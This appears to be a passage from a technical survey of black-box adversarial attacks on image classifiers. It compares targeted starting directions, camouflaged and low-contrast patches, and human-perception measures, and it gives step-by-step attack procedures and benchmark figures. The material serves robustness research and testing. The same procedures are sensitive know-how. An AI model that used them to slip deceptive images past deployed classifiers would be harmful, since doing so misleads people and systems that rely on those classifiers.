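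On ImageNet, even with varied candidates, the search found a working direction from a single photograph in only 42.0 per cent of trials with up to 10,000 queries. The successful searches took about 1,100 queries each, judging from the reported averages. With ten photographs, 75.1 per cent of trials succeeded.

Yuan and colleagues also report that 47.2 per cent of unaltered ImageNet directions pass the one-query test, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1 per cent that worked at any of 200 strengths. The lower figure fits the search results better.

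After finding a direction, GuidedRay flips blocks of signs and keeps a flip if a smaller r then produces the target label. An attack succeeds when r falls to 0.2 on ImageNet or 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

| Test | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, GuidedRay, one photograph | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
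| ImageNet, GuidedRay, 30 photographs | 36.2 | 50.9 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| ImageNet, HSJA, one photograph | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay, ordinary training | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay, adversarial training | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay, TRADES | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

With one photograph, GuidedRay beat all five rival attacks at every budget. The row for 30 photographs can't be fairly compared with HSJA, which had only one. On the two defended models, GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries was more than four times that of the best rival, but it still failed on 94 per cent of images. Yuan and colleagues did not test defended ImageNet models.

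Part of GuidedRay's early lead comes from its block-flipping refinement. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the block flipping with a cruder random version, the success rate on CIFAR-10 at 500 queries fell from 14.4 to 5.5 per cent. RayS, which uses no target-class photograph, reached 5.2 per cent.

### A start that costs no queries

Liu and colleagues also search over equal shifts, but their attack, DPAttack, is untargeted and needs no second photograph. It builds its main starting direction from the original image alone:

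1. Divide the image into small blocks, for example 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each block. This is the operation that JPEG compression uses to describe a block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, or frequencies.
3. Measure how much the strength of each frequency varies from block to block.
4. Draw random strengths that vary by the same amounts, convert them back into pixels, and keep only the signs.

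These steps require no queries, but the attacker then needs some to find how far to move in that direction. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the nearest wrong label in this direction was 26.1, compared with 46.7 for random noise, 54.2 for a random photograph of another class, and 150.1 for RayS's usual start, which brightens every value equally.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the gradient of the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. Let u be the list of signs of this gradient, s the starting direction and d the number of values. The theorem states that

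(1/d)·E[s·u] ≥ γ − ε > 0,

where E is the average over random draws. The left side is the share of signs that match the gradient minus the share that do not. For ordinary random noise it is zero, because half the signs match by chance.

The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. First, the starting pattern and a mathematical stand-in for the gradient must both follow normal distributions and correlate positively, on average. The quantity γ measures how well their signs agree. Second, the error ε from using the stand-in instead of the true gradient must be smaller than γ. A label-only attacker can't check either assumption for a particular classifier.

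The theorem doesn't guarantee a large advantage. If the correlation were 0.1 at every pixel and ε were zero, about 53.2 per cent of the signs would match. Concluding that better agreement brings the decision boundary closer also requires assuming that the boundary is locally flat.

Measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images support the assumptions only in part. Liu and colleagues disturbed one frequency at a time and compared each network's sensitivity with how much that frequency varies in ordinary photographs. On the vision transformer ViT-B-32, the correlation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel that affected all the networks most. The starting point still worked well on ResNet-50, so the theory may not fully explain its success.

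None of this helps the attacker reach a chosen class. Liu and colleagues note that their method captures which frequencies matter but not how they line up in an image of the target class, and they suggest taking the alignment from such an image.

### Using a surrogate's adversarial example

An attacker with a surrogate model can run a gradient attack on it and use the result as a starting direction, even if the adversarial example doesn't transfer. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tests this kind of start in untargeted attacks. In its targeted attacks, every method starts from the same photograph of the target class, and the surrogate helps only during refinement.

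Ray search looks for the direction θ in which the target region is closest. Let g(θ) be the distance to that region, which the attacker measures with a binary search. The surrogate suggests a change of direction p, and the attacker tests how much a small step of size σ in that direction changes the distance:

w = (g(θ + σp) − g(θ)) / σ.

The attack weights the surrogate's suggestion by w, so a suggestion that barely affects the distance has little influence. It also tries random changes, using only one query on each to learn whether the distance rises or falls. According to the paper's analysis, for a 299 × 299 image, one surrogate improves the estimate of the best direction if the cosine similarity between its suggestion and the true gradient of g exceeds about 0.0015. Two unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.002 by chance, so almost any useful information is enough.

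In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, which takes 299 × 299 images, this method reached a mean distance of 23.0 after 8,000 queries with two surrogates. A simpler version that uses only signs, even for the surrogates, reached 19.3. Sign-OPT, the same kind of search without a surrogate, reached 32.1, and the biased attack of Brunner and colleagues reached 33.2 or 34.1, depending on the surrogate. At 1,000 queries, the first version was ahead of the simpler one, with a mean of 60.2 compared with 69.5.

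Surrogates helped less against a vision transformer. After 8,000 queries, the simpler version reached 14.4 with two surrogates, while Sign-OPT reached 16.5.

### Giving up resemblance

An "input-free" attack from 2018 starts from a grey image and changes it until the classifier returns the target label. The result does not have to resemble an original photograph or any other particular picture.

Starting from a grey image makes the task easier but changes what a success means, because a grey image has no correct label to replace. If a classifier labels the altered image "lion", the tester learns that the network can mistake something else for a lion, but not how small a change would make it mislabel a real photograph. The number of queries therefore can't be compared with those for the other attacks.

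### Why the advantage fades with more queries

A good starting point saves the attacker queries. If the distance falls at a steady percentage rate between the budgets in TEA's published results, CGBA-H alone needs roughly 1,200 to 1,400 more queries than TEA to reach the same median distance on ResNet-50, at every budget from 1,000 to 15,000. That many queries can remove a large part of the distance early on, but they make little difference by 15,000 queries because refinement has slowed so much.

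The head start from TEA can also disappear as the query budget grows. On the vision transformer, it was about 900 queries at a budget of 1,000 but almost nothing at 5,000, and by 15,000 queries CGBA-H did slightly better without TEA. This may be because TEA leads to a part of the target region from which refinement can't get as close to the original image. Swaminathan and Akgün note that CGBA-H does not explore elsewhere once it is stuck in a narrow region.

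*Boosting Ray Search* shows a similar reversal in its untargeted tests. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distances for the surrogate start and for the best of 100 random directions, with the same refinement in both cases.

| Queries | Inception-v4, random start | Inception-v4, surrogate start | ViT, random start | ViT, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
| 8,000 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
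| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

DPAttack's lead shrinks faster, partly because untargeted attacks soon succeed on nearly every image. With a limit of 0.05 per value on ResNet-50, its success rate was higher than that of ADBA, the strongest competing attack at low query counts, by 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries, 16.5 at 100 and 4.5 at 500. Both attacks succeeded on all 200 images by 5,000 queries.

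This comparison changes the search as well as the starting point. DPAttack groups neighbouring values with the same sign and flips them together, while ADBA divides the image into equal pieces. When Liu and colleagues used ADBA's search to attack a vision transformer, 77.0 per cent of attacks succeeded within 500 queries from their full set of starting directions, compared with 76.5 per cent from a random photograph. With their own search, 85.5 per cent succeeded from their starting directions and 76.0 per cent from a random photograph. The new start was therefore useful only with a search that preserved its pattern.

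On ImageNet, GuidedRay's lead over the best rival grew from 2.1 percentage points at 500 queries to 8.5 at 3,000, then fell to 4.7 at 5,000. The gap was also widest at 3,000 queries on both CIFAR datasets. An attack counts as a success only once it is within the limit, so a better start may not raise the success rate until the attack has used enough queries to refine it.

### How a pasted patch might compare

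None of the main comparisons in these four papers includes a pasted patch. The papers also use different measures, so a tester can't rank the starting points by their published success rates.

| Source | Type of attack | Limit on ImageNet | Equivalent ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaminathan and Akgün | Targeted | None fixed | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Targeted | 0.2 per value | Up to 77.6 |
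| Liu and colleagues | Untargeted | 0.05 per value | Up to 19.4 |
| *Boosting Ray Search* | Both | ℓ2 distance of √(0.001 × d) | 12.3, or 16.4 at 299 × 299 |

The conversion works in only one direction, because an image at an ℓ2 distance of 19.4 may have a few values that changed by much more than 0.05.

TEA is easiest to compare with a pasted patch at the point where it has cut the distance to the original image by 60 per cent. Since the distance grows with the square root of the patch's area, a patch that covers less than 16 per cent of the picture gives a larger cut before any refinement, provided the two photographs differ evenly across the picture. Diehl and colleagues' image with a lion patch was 81 per cent closer to the original than the full lion photograph was, and they usually found a working patch within ten queries. TEA needed 251 queries on average to reach 60 per cent, though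 it had only one photograph per image and no surrogate.

With a typical difference of 0.3 per value, a 60 per cent cut reduces the distance from 116 to about 47, which is still well above the usual threshold of 19.4. TEA's median distance fell below 19.4 between 2,500 and 5,000 queries on all four networks, while the untuned patch attack of 2019 reached its equivalent threshold at a median of 1,541 queries. This comparison favours the patch, but the two attacks were tested on different networks and image pairs.

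The result of a comparison with GuidedRay would probably depend on the choice of norm. A lion's face on a water bottle is likely to change some pixel values by more than 0.2, so it would fail GuidedRay's test until refinement had reduced every change to 0.2 or less. But a GuidedRay image that just meets this limit can be at an ℓ2 distance of 77.6, four times the threshold of 19.4. After 100 queries, TEA's median ℓ2 distance on ResNet-50 was already below 77.6, at 73.2.

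## Making the change harder to see

An attacker can make a change less visible by changing fewer pixels or by changing each pixel less. The ℓ2 distance from the original depends on both, so quadrupling a patch's area and halving its contrast leaves the distance the same. But the two versions may differ in how visible they are to people and how strongly they affect the classifier.

### Few pixels with large changes

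A change to very few pixels is still visible if each pixel changes a lot. According to *AutoAdversary* (2022), an attack allowed to change each value by up to 128/255, about half the range, needs only a few pixels, but the result is easy to see. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* mentions a similar trade-off for patches on clothing, where the strongest patterns often have high contrast and look less plausible.

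In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) changed 0.04 per cent of the pixels in one photograph (about 20 in a 224 × 224 image). This produced a wrong label but left clearly visible marks. They then changed 2.7 per cent of the pixels, almost 70 times as many. The change was still visible when every pixel had the same limit on how much it could change, but not when each pixel's limit depended on its surroundings.

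Their local limit allows a colour value x to change only to

y = (1 + λσ)·x, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ.

To find σ, the attacker takes the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same with its two vertical neighbours, and uses the square root of the smaller result. The constant κ sets how strong the change may be. With κ at 0.4, a value of 0.5 in a textured area with a standard deviation of 0.04 may change by up to 0.04 in either direction. On a plain wall, σ is zero and the value can't change. The same is true along a clean vertical or horizontal edge, because the colour stays constant in one direction. Each pixel has one λ for all three colours, so the change mostly affects its brightness rather than its hue.

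These limits made the attack much weaker. Croce and Hein tested an ordinary network on 500 small CIFAR-10 pictures. When a score-based search could change up to 10 pixels without local limits, the network still classified 2.2 per cent of the pictures correctly. With the limits, it classified 52.4 per cent correctly even when the search could change up to 100 pixels, or 27.6 per cent if the attacker used gradients.

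### Searching inside the main object

*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) limits both the size of each change and the number of changed pixels. Each pixel value either stays the same or moves by exactly 0.05. The attack is untargeted and needs the classifier's scores. Its salient region is the main object in the attacked image.

A separate network for detecting salient objects finds this region from the picture alone, so the attacker needs neither the classifier's gradients nor a surrogate. The search then works as follows:

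1. Divide the picture, resized to 256 × 256 pixels, into blocks of 16 × 16 and keep only the parts inside the main object.
2. Raise all values in a block by 0.05 and query the classifier, then do the same with a reduction of 0.05. Repeat this for every block.
3. Rank the blocks by how much they reduce the margin between the correct label and its closest rival.
4. Keep the change to the most influential block if it improves on the best result so far. Split that block into four, try reversing the change in each quarter, and continue with the best quarter in the same way.
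5. When splitting no longer helps, return to the next most influential block. If the label still hasn't changed after all the blocks, halve the starting block size and repeat.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so most of the object usually stays untouched. On average, it changed 3.4 per cent of the pixels, equivalent to about nine of the starting blocks.

Dai and colleagues tested it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with Inception-v3. They measured visibility with MAD, an image-quality score designed to match human judgements, and an adversarial image passed if it scored 30 or less. The table gives results for a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack changes random squares by 0.05, and Parsimonious Attack shifts every value in the picture up or down by that amount.

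| Attack | Success | Success and passed | Pixels changed | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 30.2% | 99.7% | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 25.4 |
| Square Attack, main object only | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 14.6 |
| Parsimonious Attack | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 22.2 |
| Parsimonious Attack, main object only | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 13.5 |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 3.6 |

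The Saliency Attack's success rate was 7.2 percentage points lower than Square Attack's, but its rate of successes that also passed the visibility limit was 83.4 points higher. The gap in success rate narrowed as the number of queries increased. The Saliency Attack succeeded on 84.3 per cent of images with 3,000 queries and 94.8 per cent with 30,000.

Restricting an existing attack to the main object was not enough to make the change hard to see. Square Attack's pass rate rose, but more than three-quarters of its pictures still failed the test. Parsimonious Attack's average MAD score improved from 53.0 to 45.4, but this brought few images below 30, and its pass rate fell slightly. Both restricted attacks still changed about a third of the picture.

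The Boundary Attack, the only one in the table that works with labels alone, was far from finished after 10,000 queries. Its pass rate rose to 46.0 per cent after 30,000.

### How much the object and the block size matter

Dai and colleagues ran the same block search on 1,000 pictures under three different restrictions to separate the effect of the object from the effect of the search.

| Where the attack may change pixels | Success | Success and passed | Pixels changed | Average queries |
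|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the main object | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 1,958 |
| Outside the main object | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% | 3,128 |
| Anywhere | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 2,563 |

Most of the benefit came from changing only a few influential blocks. Even without information about the object, the search met the limit on 79.6 per cent of pictures. Restricting it to the object raised that share by 6.6 percentage points and saved about 600 queries, but lowered the success rate by 1.9 points. The two versions often found the same or nearly the same change because the influential blocks were usually on the object anyway.

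The attack needed to change more pixels outside the object than on it, and still failed more often there. A change in the background may therefore attract less attention because of its location, but the attacker has to make it larger.

Dai and colleagues also varied the starting block size from 128 down to 8 pixels. Smaller blocks made the changes less visible, but the success rate peaked at 16 pixels. In one photograph of a dog, the attack changed roughly the whole face when it started with 128-pixel blocks, but only part of an ear when it started with blocks of 32 or 16.

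The peak comes from the number of queries each block size needs. A 256 × 256 picture has only 4 blocks that are 128 pixels wide, so testing each with a positive and a negative change takes 8 queries. It has 256 blocks that are 16 pixels wide, which take up to 512 queries, and 1,024 that are 8 pixels wide, which take up to 2,048. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the smallest blocks leave fewer for refining the change.

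A simpler greedy search, tested with one block size at a time, shows the same conflict more clearly:

| Block width | Success | Success and passed | Pixels changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20.6% | 18.4% | 12.8% | 57 |
| 64 | 37.4% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 512 |
| 32 | 56.0% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 2,727 |
| 16 | 35.4% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 4,039 |

With 16-pixel blocks, almost every successful image met the visibility limit, but the attack failed on nearly two-thirds of pictures. Starting with larger blocks and splitting them avoids many of these failures, because the attacker isn't limited to one size.

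An attacker who sees only labels can't rank blocks this way, but can work in the opposite direction with PAR, a method by Shi and colleagues that restores the original image square by square.

### A patch that imitates what it covers

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) keeps the patch's area fixed and reduces its contrast. The patch is 40 × 40 pixels, or 3.2 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture. The search looks for a patch that changes the label and is as close as possible, in ℓ2 distance, to the part of the picture it covers.

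The attacker paints the patch from 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles on a black square. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The search therefore adjusts 700 numbers instead of the patch's 4,800 pixel values.

At most steps, the attacker adds a small random change to the circles, queries the classifier, and compares the new patch with the old one. If only one produces a wrong label, the attacker keeps it; if both do, the attacker keeps the one closer to the original picture. The patch starts as a jumble of coloured circles, but this selection gradually gives it the colours of the area beneath it.

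Every fifth step tries a new position instead. A move that makes the attack worse can still be accepted, with probability

exp(−Δ/(T/k)),

where Δ is the increase in the loss, T is a constant (300 in the tests) and k is the number of the step. As k grows, the search accepts fewer bad moves. This method, called simulated annealing, helps the patch leave a position that is better than its neighbours but worse than others further away.

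CamoPatch uses the classifier's scores. Williams and Li gave it 10,000 queries per picture and compared it with Patch-RS, the patch version of Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS. They also compared it with a version of Patch-RS adapted to minimise the distance, since the original was not designed to hide its patch. The table gives untargeted results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures per network.

| Network | CamoPatch: success | CamoPatch: distance | Patch-RS: success | Patch-RS: distance | Adapted Patch-RS: distance |
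|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 0.08 | 84.1% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 0.09 | 93.2% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.0% | 0.09 | 81.0% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 94.0% | 0.15 | 88.0% | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The distances seem to be scaled to the size of the patch, because an unscaled distance for a patch of extreme colours would be around 40. If they are root mean squares, the total ℓ2 distance on ResNet-50 was about 5.5 for CamoPatch's patches and about 46 for Patch-RS's. The usual threshold for this image size is 19.4.

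Adapting Patch-RS helped only partly, because it sets red, green and blue each to 0 or 1 and so can't reproduce a beige wall or a grey bottle. CamoPatch can use any colour. Lower contrast reduced success only slightly here, and CamoPatch succeeded more often than Patch-RS on three of the four networks in the table, though part of this advantage may come from its different search method.

The attack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than the ordinary one, but it needed a patch with almost twice the distance to do so. The success rate alone would make the defence look useless because it leaves out this larger distance.

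The average distance can also hide the trade-off because it includes only successful attacks. On an adversarially trained WideResNet, simulated annealing raised the success rate from 83.0 to 87.0 per cent, but the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.14. Williams and Li suggest that the extra successes were on difficult pictures that needed larger changes. An attack can therefore appear less visible because it fails on difficult pictures.

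For attackers with label-only access, Williams and Li suggest estimating scores with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which would multiply the number of queries.

### Spreading the change over a larger patch

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) presents an attack that reduces contrast. It uses gradients, which require full access to the classifier, so an attacker who sees only labels can't run it. But the attack is targeted, and the paper directly tests the effect of patch size.

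IAP begins by choosing a position where the classifier is sensitive and people are not. For each possible position of the patch, the attacker adds up

G = Σ J/S

over all the pixels it would cover. J comes from Grad-CAM and shows how much each location supports the correct label. S estimates how easily people would notice a change there and is defined as 1/(σ + a), where σ measures local variation much as in Croce and Hein's method, and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A textured part of the water bottle would score highly, while a plain wall or a smooth part of the bottle would not.

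The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels it covers. At each step, the attacker changes its values δ to

δ_new = δ·(1 − η·g/S),

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the three colours. Textured areas change more because S is small there. The three colours of a pixel all change by the same factor, so a brown pixel with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 might become a lighter brown with 0.72, 0.48 and 0.24, but not green. Dutta and Zhang argue that people are less sensitive to such changes in brightness than to changes in hue.

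This update rule accounts for most of the reduction in visibility. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each colour separately, the success rate rose from 99.4 to 100 per cent. But the LPIPS score inside the patch, which measures visual difference using a neural network, rose from 0.070 to 0.662. A separate penalty for noticeable changes lowered LPIPS only from 0.111 to 0.108 at its best setting.

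The researchers then varied the patch's size in attacks on a vision transformer, Swin Transformer Base. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures. The error ratio compares the strength of the picture with the size of the error, in decibels. Each extra 10 decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large.

| Share of the picture | Success | Structural similarity inside the patch | Error ratio inside the patch | Error ratio for the whole picture |
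|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 21.1 | 38.1 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 23.3 | 37.7 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 26.8 | 38.1 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.934 | 28.9 | 38.5 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 31.3 | 40.1 |

Larger patches succeeded more often and looked more like the original. Dutta and Zhang attribute this to the change being spread over a larger area, and the error ratios support their explanation. When the patch grew sixfold, from 2 to 12 per cent of the picture, the error ratio inside it rose by 7.8 decibels, so the squared error per pixel value fell by a factor of about six. The error for the whole picture hardly changed, so the attack needed about the same total change at each size.

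The step to 14 per cent doesn't fit this pattern, because the error for the whole picture fell as well. That row is identical to the main experiment's result, and the main experiment may have used different settings from the other rows.

The improvement is also smaller for the whole picture, where LPIPS fell only from 0.014 to 0.010, compared with a fall from 0.413 to 0.070 inside the patch. The patch score is probably more relevant if people notice concentrated changes, while the whole-picture score mostly compares pixels that never changed.

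### A test with people

Dutta and Zhang also tested whether people could spot the patches. Their 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82 per cent knew about adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of pictures, with one original and one altered picture in each pair. Half of the altered pictures were made with IAP and half with MPGD, a gradient attack that changes each value in a patch by at most 16/255.

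Participants could choose the left or the right picture as the altered one, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered picture in 4.2 per cent of the IAP pairs (about 12 of 280 answers) and 94.5 per cent of the MPGD pairs (about 265 of 280). The IAP figure is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing left or right because participants could answer that both pictures looked clean.

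People therefore noticed MPGD's patches despite a low limit on each pixel value, but rarely noticed IAP's changes, which had no such limit. Placement and colour may not fully explain the difference, because IAP's patches were also 25 to 51 per cent closer to the original in ℓ2 distance, judging by the error ratios on four networks. The study did not compare patch sizes, so the evidence that larger patches are less visible comes only from computed scores.

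An attacker without full access would probably get worse results. Dutta and Zhang built a version of IAP that prepares the patch on a surrogate model, then improves it with up to 12,000 score queries. It succeeded in 89 to 97 per cent of untargeted attacks on five networks, but LPIPS inside the patch was between 0.22 and 0.27. MPGD's patches, which people usually spotted, scored between 0.19 and 0.32 on ImageNet.

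### Choosing the area of a pasted patch

The smallest patch that changes the label can be more visible than a larger one. A patch 30 pixels wide that changes each value by 0.5 is as far from the original, in ℓ2 distance, as one 150 pixels wide that changes each value by 0.1. A search for the smallest area, such as DevoPatch, would choose the smaller patch. The IAP results suggest that the larger, fainter patch could be harder to see, but it is only useful if the classifier still returns the target label.

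The patch's initial size matters even if the attacker plans to fade it. Brunner and colleagues' difference mask confines refinement to the original patch, so a smaller patch concentrates the change in fewer values. If refinement ended at an ℓ2 distance of 10, a patch 30 pixels wide would differ from the original by 0.19 per value, compared with 0.08 for one 75 pixels wide. With the larger patch, the attacker would have to search 16,875 values instead of 2,700, so reaching that distance would probably take more queries.

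A pasted photograph may be easier to notice than IAP's patches, however. IAP starts from the original pixels and can use any pattern that affects the classifier. A lion's face has a familiar shape that people might recognise at a contrast where they would miss irregular changes in brightness. Enlarging the face could also make it easier to recognise. Dutta and Zhang did not test pasted objects, and the largest patch in their size test covered 14 per cent of the picture.

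The patch's position creates a similar conflict. Diehl and colleagues ranked candidates by ℓ2 distance, which favours plain backgrounds, while Croce and Hein's limits and IAP both favour textured areas, where people are less likely to notice a change. A tester could instead rank candidates by a distance that gives more weight to pixels where the original picture is smooth. This would take no extra queries, but a less visible candidate might be further away in ℓ2 distance and need more refinement to meet the usual threshold.

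## Measuring whether people notice the change

Diehl and colleagues wrote that their changes became "virtually imperceptible" after fewer than 1,000 queries, and they gave an ℓ2 distance of 1.47 for a refined picture. They did not report testing this with people. They also argued that measures based on human cognition should replace the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

### What the ℓ2 distance leaves out

The ℓ2 distance doesn't show how concentrated a change is. The usual threshold of 25.89 allows a change of 0.05 per value across a whole 299 × 299 image, or 0.30 per value if the change is confined to a patch of 50 × 50 pixels. The table lists the change per value for squares of several widths, along with its equivalent in the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

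| Width of the changed square | Change per value at 25.89 | Change per value at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 0.60 (152 levels) | 0.034 (9 levels) |
| 50 pixels | 0.30 (76 levels) | 0.017 (4 levels) |
| 100 pixels | 0.15 (38 levels) | 0.008 (2 levels) |
| 299 pixels (whole image) | 0.05 (13 levels) | 0.003 (less than 1 level) |

These patch widths are assumptions, because the size of the patch in the refined picture can't be worked out from the distance alone. If the patch were 50 pixels wide, it would still differ from the original by about 4 levels per value. If the same distance were spread over the whole image, the difference would be less than one level per value.

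The ℓ2 distance also doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. If the pixel differences that form a faint lion's face were shuffled within the patch, the distance would stay the same, but the face would turn into grain. Conversely, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, although few people would notice the shift if they saw the two versions separately.

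### Scores built to follow human judgement

Image-quality scores are designed to account for how people see. Dai and colleagues used most apparent distortion (MAD), which compares an altered picture with its original in two ways. The first is based on how people search a picture for distortions that are barely visible. It uses brightness to estimate where a distortion would be visible, then combines the resulting map with the size of the error at each place. The second is based on how people try to make out a picture's content when the distortion is obvious. It breaks both pictures down into patterns of different sizes and orientations and compares their statistics. The final score blends the two results, with a weight that depends on how strong the distortion is.

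The score for a refined patch should therefore depend mostly on the detection part, and the score for a freshly pasted one mostly on the appearance part. But neither part measures whether an object belongs in the scene. A sharp, well-lit lion's face on a water bottle is out of place, but it isn't distorted the way a noisy or blurred photograph is.

MAD and ℓ2 distance can rank the same attacks differently. The table gives averages from Dai and colleagues' experiments. A lower score on either measure means a smaller change.

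| Attack | ℓ2 distance | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search on the main object, 128-pixel blocks | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Saliency Attack, outside the main object | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| Square Attack, main object only | 14.6 | 38.7 |
| Parsimonious Attack, main object only | 13.5 | 45.4 |

The greedy search changed the pictures more than the second attack did, as measured by ℓ2 distance, but its MAD score was only about half as high. Part of this gap may come from the choice of pictures, since the greedy search succeeded on far fewer of them.

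Dai and colleagues chose MAD because of a 2019 study by Fezza and colleagues, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. Dai and colleagues report that the study collected human ratings of adversarial images on a large scale, and that MAD matched the ratings more closely than any other score tested, including the ℓ2 distance. This supports using MAD to compare attacks, but it doesn't establish the score at which a change becomes invisible.

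The limit of 30 that Dai and colleagues used for their pass rates has weaker support. They used the Boundary Attack to make pictures with MAD scores of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, then judged by eye, without independent raters, that 30 was roughly low enough. The Boundary Attack's changes covered nearly the whole picture, so a limit chosen by looking at them may not suit a compact patch. Changing the limit to 20 or 40 changes the pass rate of their Saliency Attack, but the attack still leads its rivals for most of the query range.

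LPIPS, the score that Dutta and Zhang used for their camouflaged patches, compares a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures at several layers. It averages the differences over all positions, which dilutes a small local change. If a patch covers 2 per cent of the picture and the rest is unchanged, the score for the whole picture is roughly 2 per cent of the score inside the patch.

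Dutta and Zhang's whole-picture scores therefore changed much less with patch size than their scores inside the patch. A tester can avoid most of this dilution by scoring only the area around the patch. The result then depends on how much unchanged background the tester includes, so comparisons need a fixed cropping rule.

### Noise of known strength

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people from the recruitment platform Prolific to spot adversarial noise in photographs of birds. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. Participants first saw a clean picture with a strongly altered one, then a clean picture with a barely altered one, so they knew what to look for and that it might be hard to see. They then judged 50 pictures, one at a time, as altered or not. These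 were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and at all four attack strengths.

People almost always missed the faintest changes. They spotted the change in most pictures at a limit of 4 levels, and in more than 80 per cent at a limit of 8. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks with a limit of 8 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. The usual ℓ2 threshold is looser, since it allows a change of about 13 levels in every value, but a smooth change of that size might be harder to see than noise.

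The task may have been easier than judging a single unfamiliar picture, because each participant saw the same bird five times and could compare the versions from memory. Also, four-fifths of the pictures were altered, which may have encouraged people to answer "altered" when unsure.

These results raise doubts about whether the change in the refined picture, at a distance of 1.47, would go unnoticed. If the patch was 50 pixels wide, the average change within it was about as large as the limit at which most people noticed the noise. But the noise could cover the whole photograph, while the patch would cover less than 3 per cent of it. A small altered area is harder to spot, though the outline of a familiar face might make a weak change easier to recognise. The survey can't show which effect is stronger.

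### Equal limits, unequal visibility

Two image changes can differ greatly in how visible they are, even with the same limit on how far each pixel value can move. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared four attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 16 levels. Ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and selected the 20 that looked most altered.

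The table also gives the average ℓ2 figures from the paper's main experiment. They appear to be root mean squares per value, since none exceeds the limit of 16/255, or about 0.063.

| Attack | Pictures that participants flagged | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |

The ℓ2 figures explain part of the difference, because participants flagged the two attacks with smaller changes less often. But they flagged AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, even though AnyAttack's typical change was slightly smaller, so the pattern of the noise must matter as well as its size.

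Participants were told that half of the 40 pictures were altered, but all of them were. Because everyone had to select 20, the average across the four attacks would have been 50 per cent even if nobody could see any change. These percentages therefore show which attacks looked worse than others, but not how often a person would notice any of them.

### Testing whether altered pictures pass as real

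In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) developed a standard procedure for testing whether people can tell altered pictures from real ones. They used it to test six attacks, with 346 participants in total. Three attacks recolour a picture, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw it. None pastes in an object from another photograph.

Each participant goes through these steps:

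1. Pass a colour-vision test with five images.
2. Look at six pairs, each with one real and one edited picture, and pick out the edited one in at least five.
3. Rate 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures are chosen at random, so a participant may not see both versions of the same one.
4. Pass an attention test hidden among the ratings. Three extra pictures are obviously corrupted, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more of the six is excluded.

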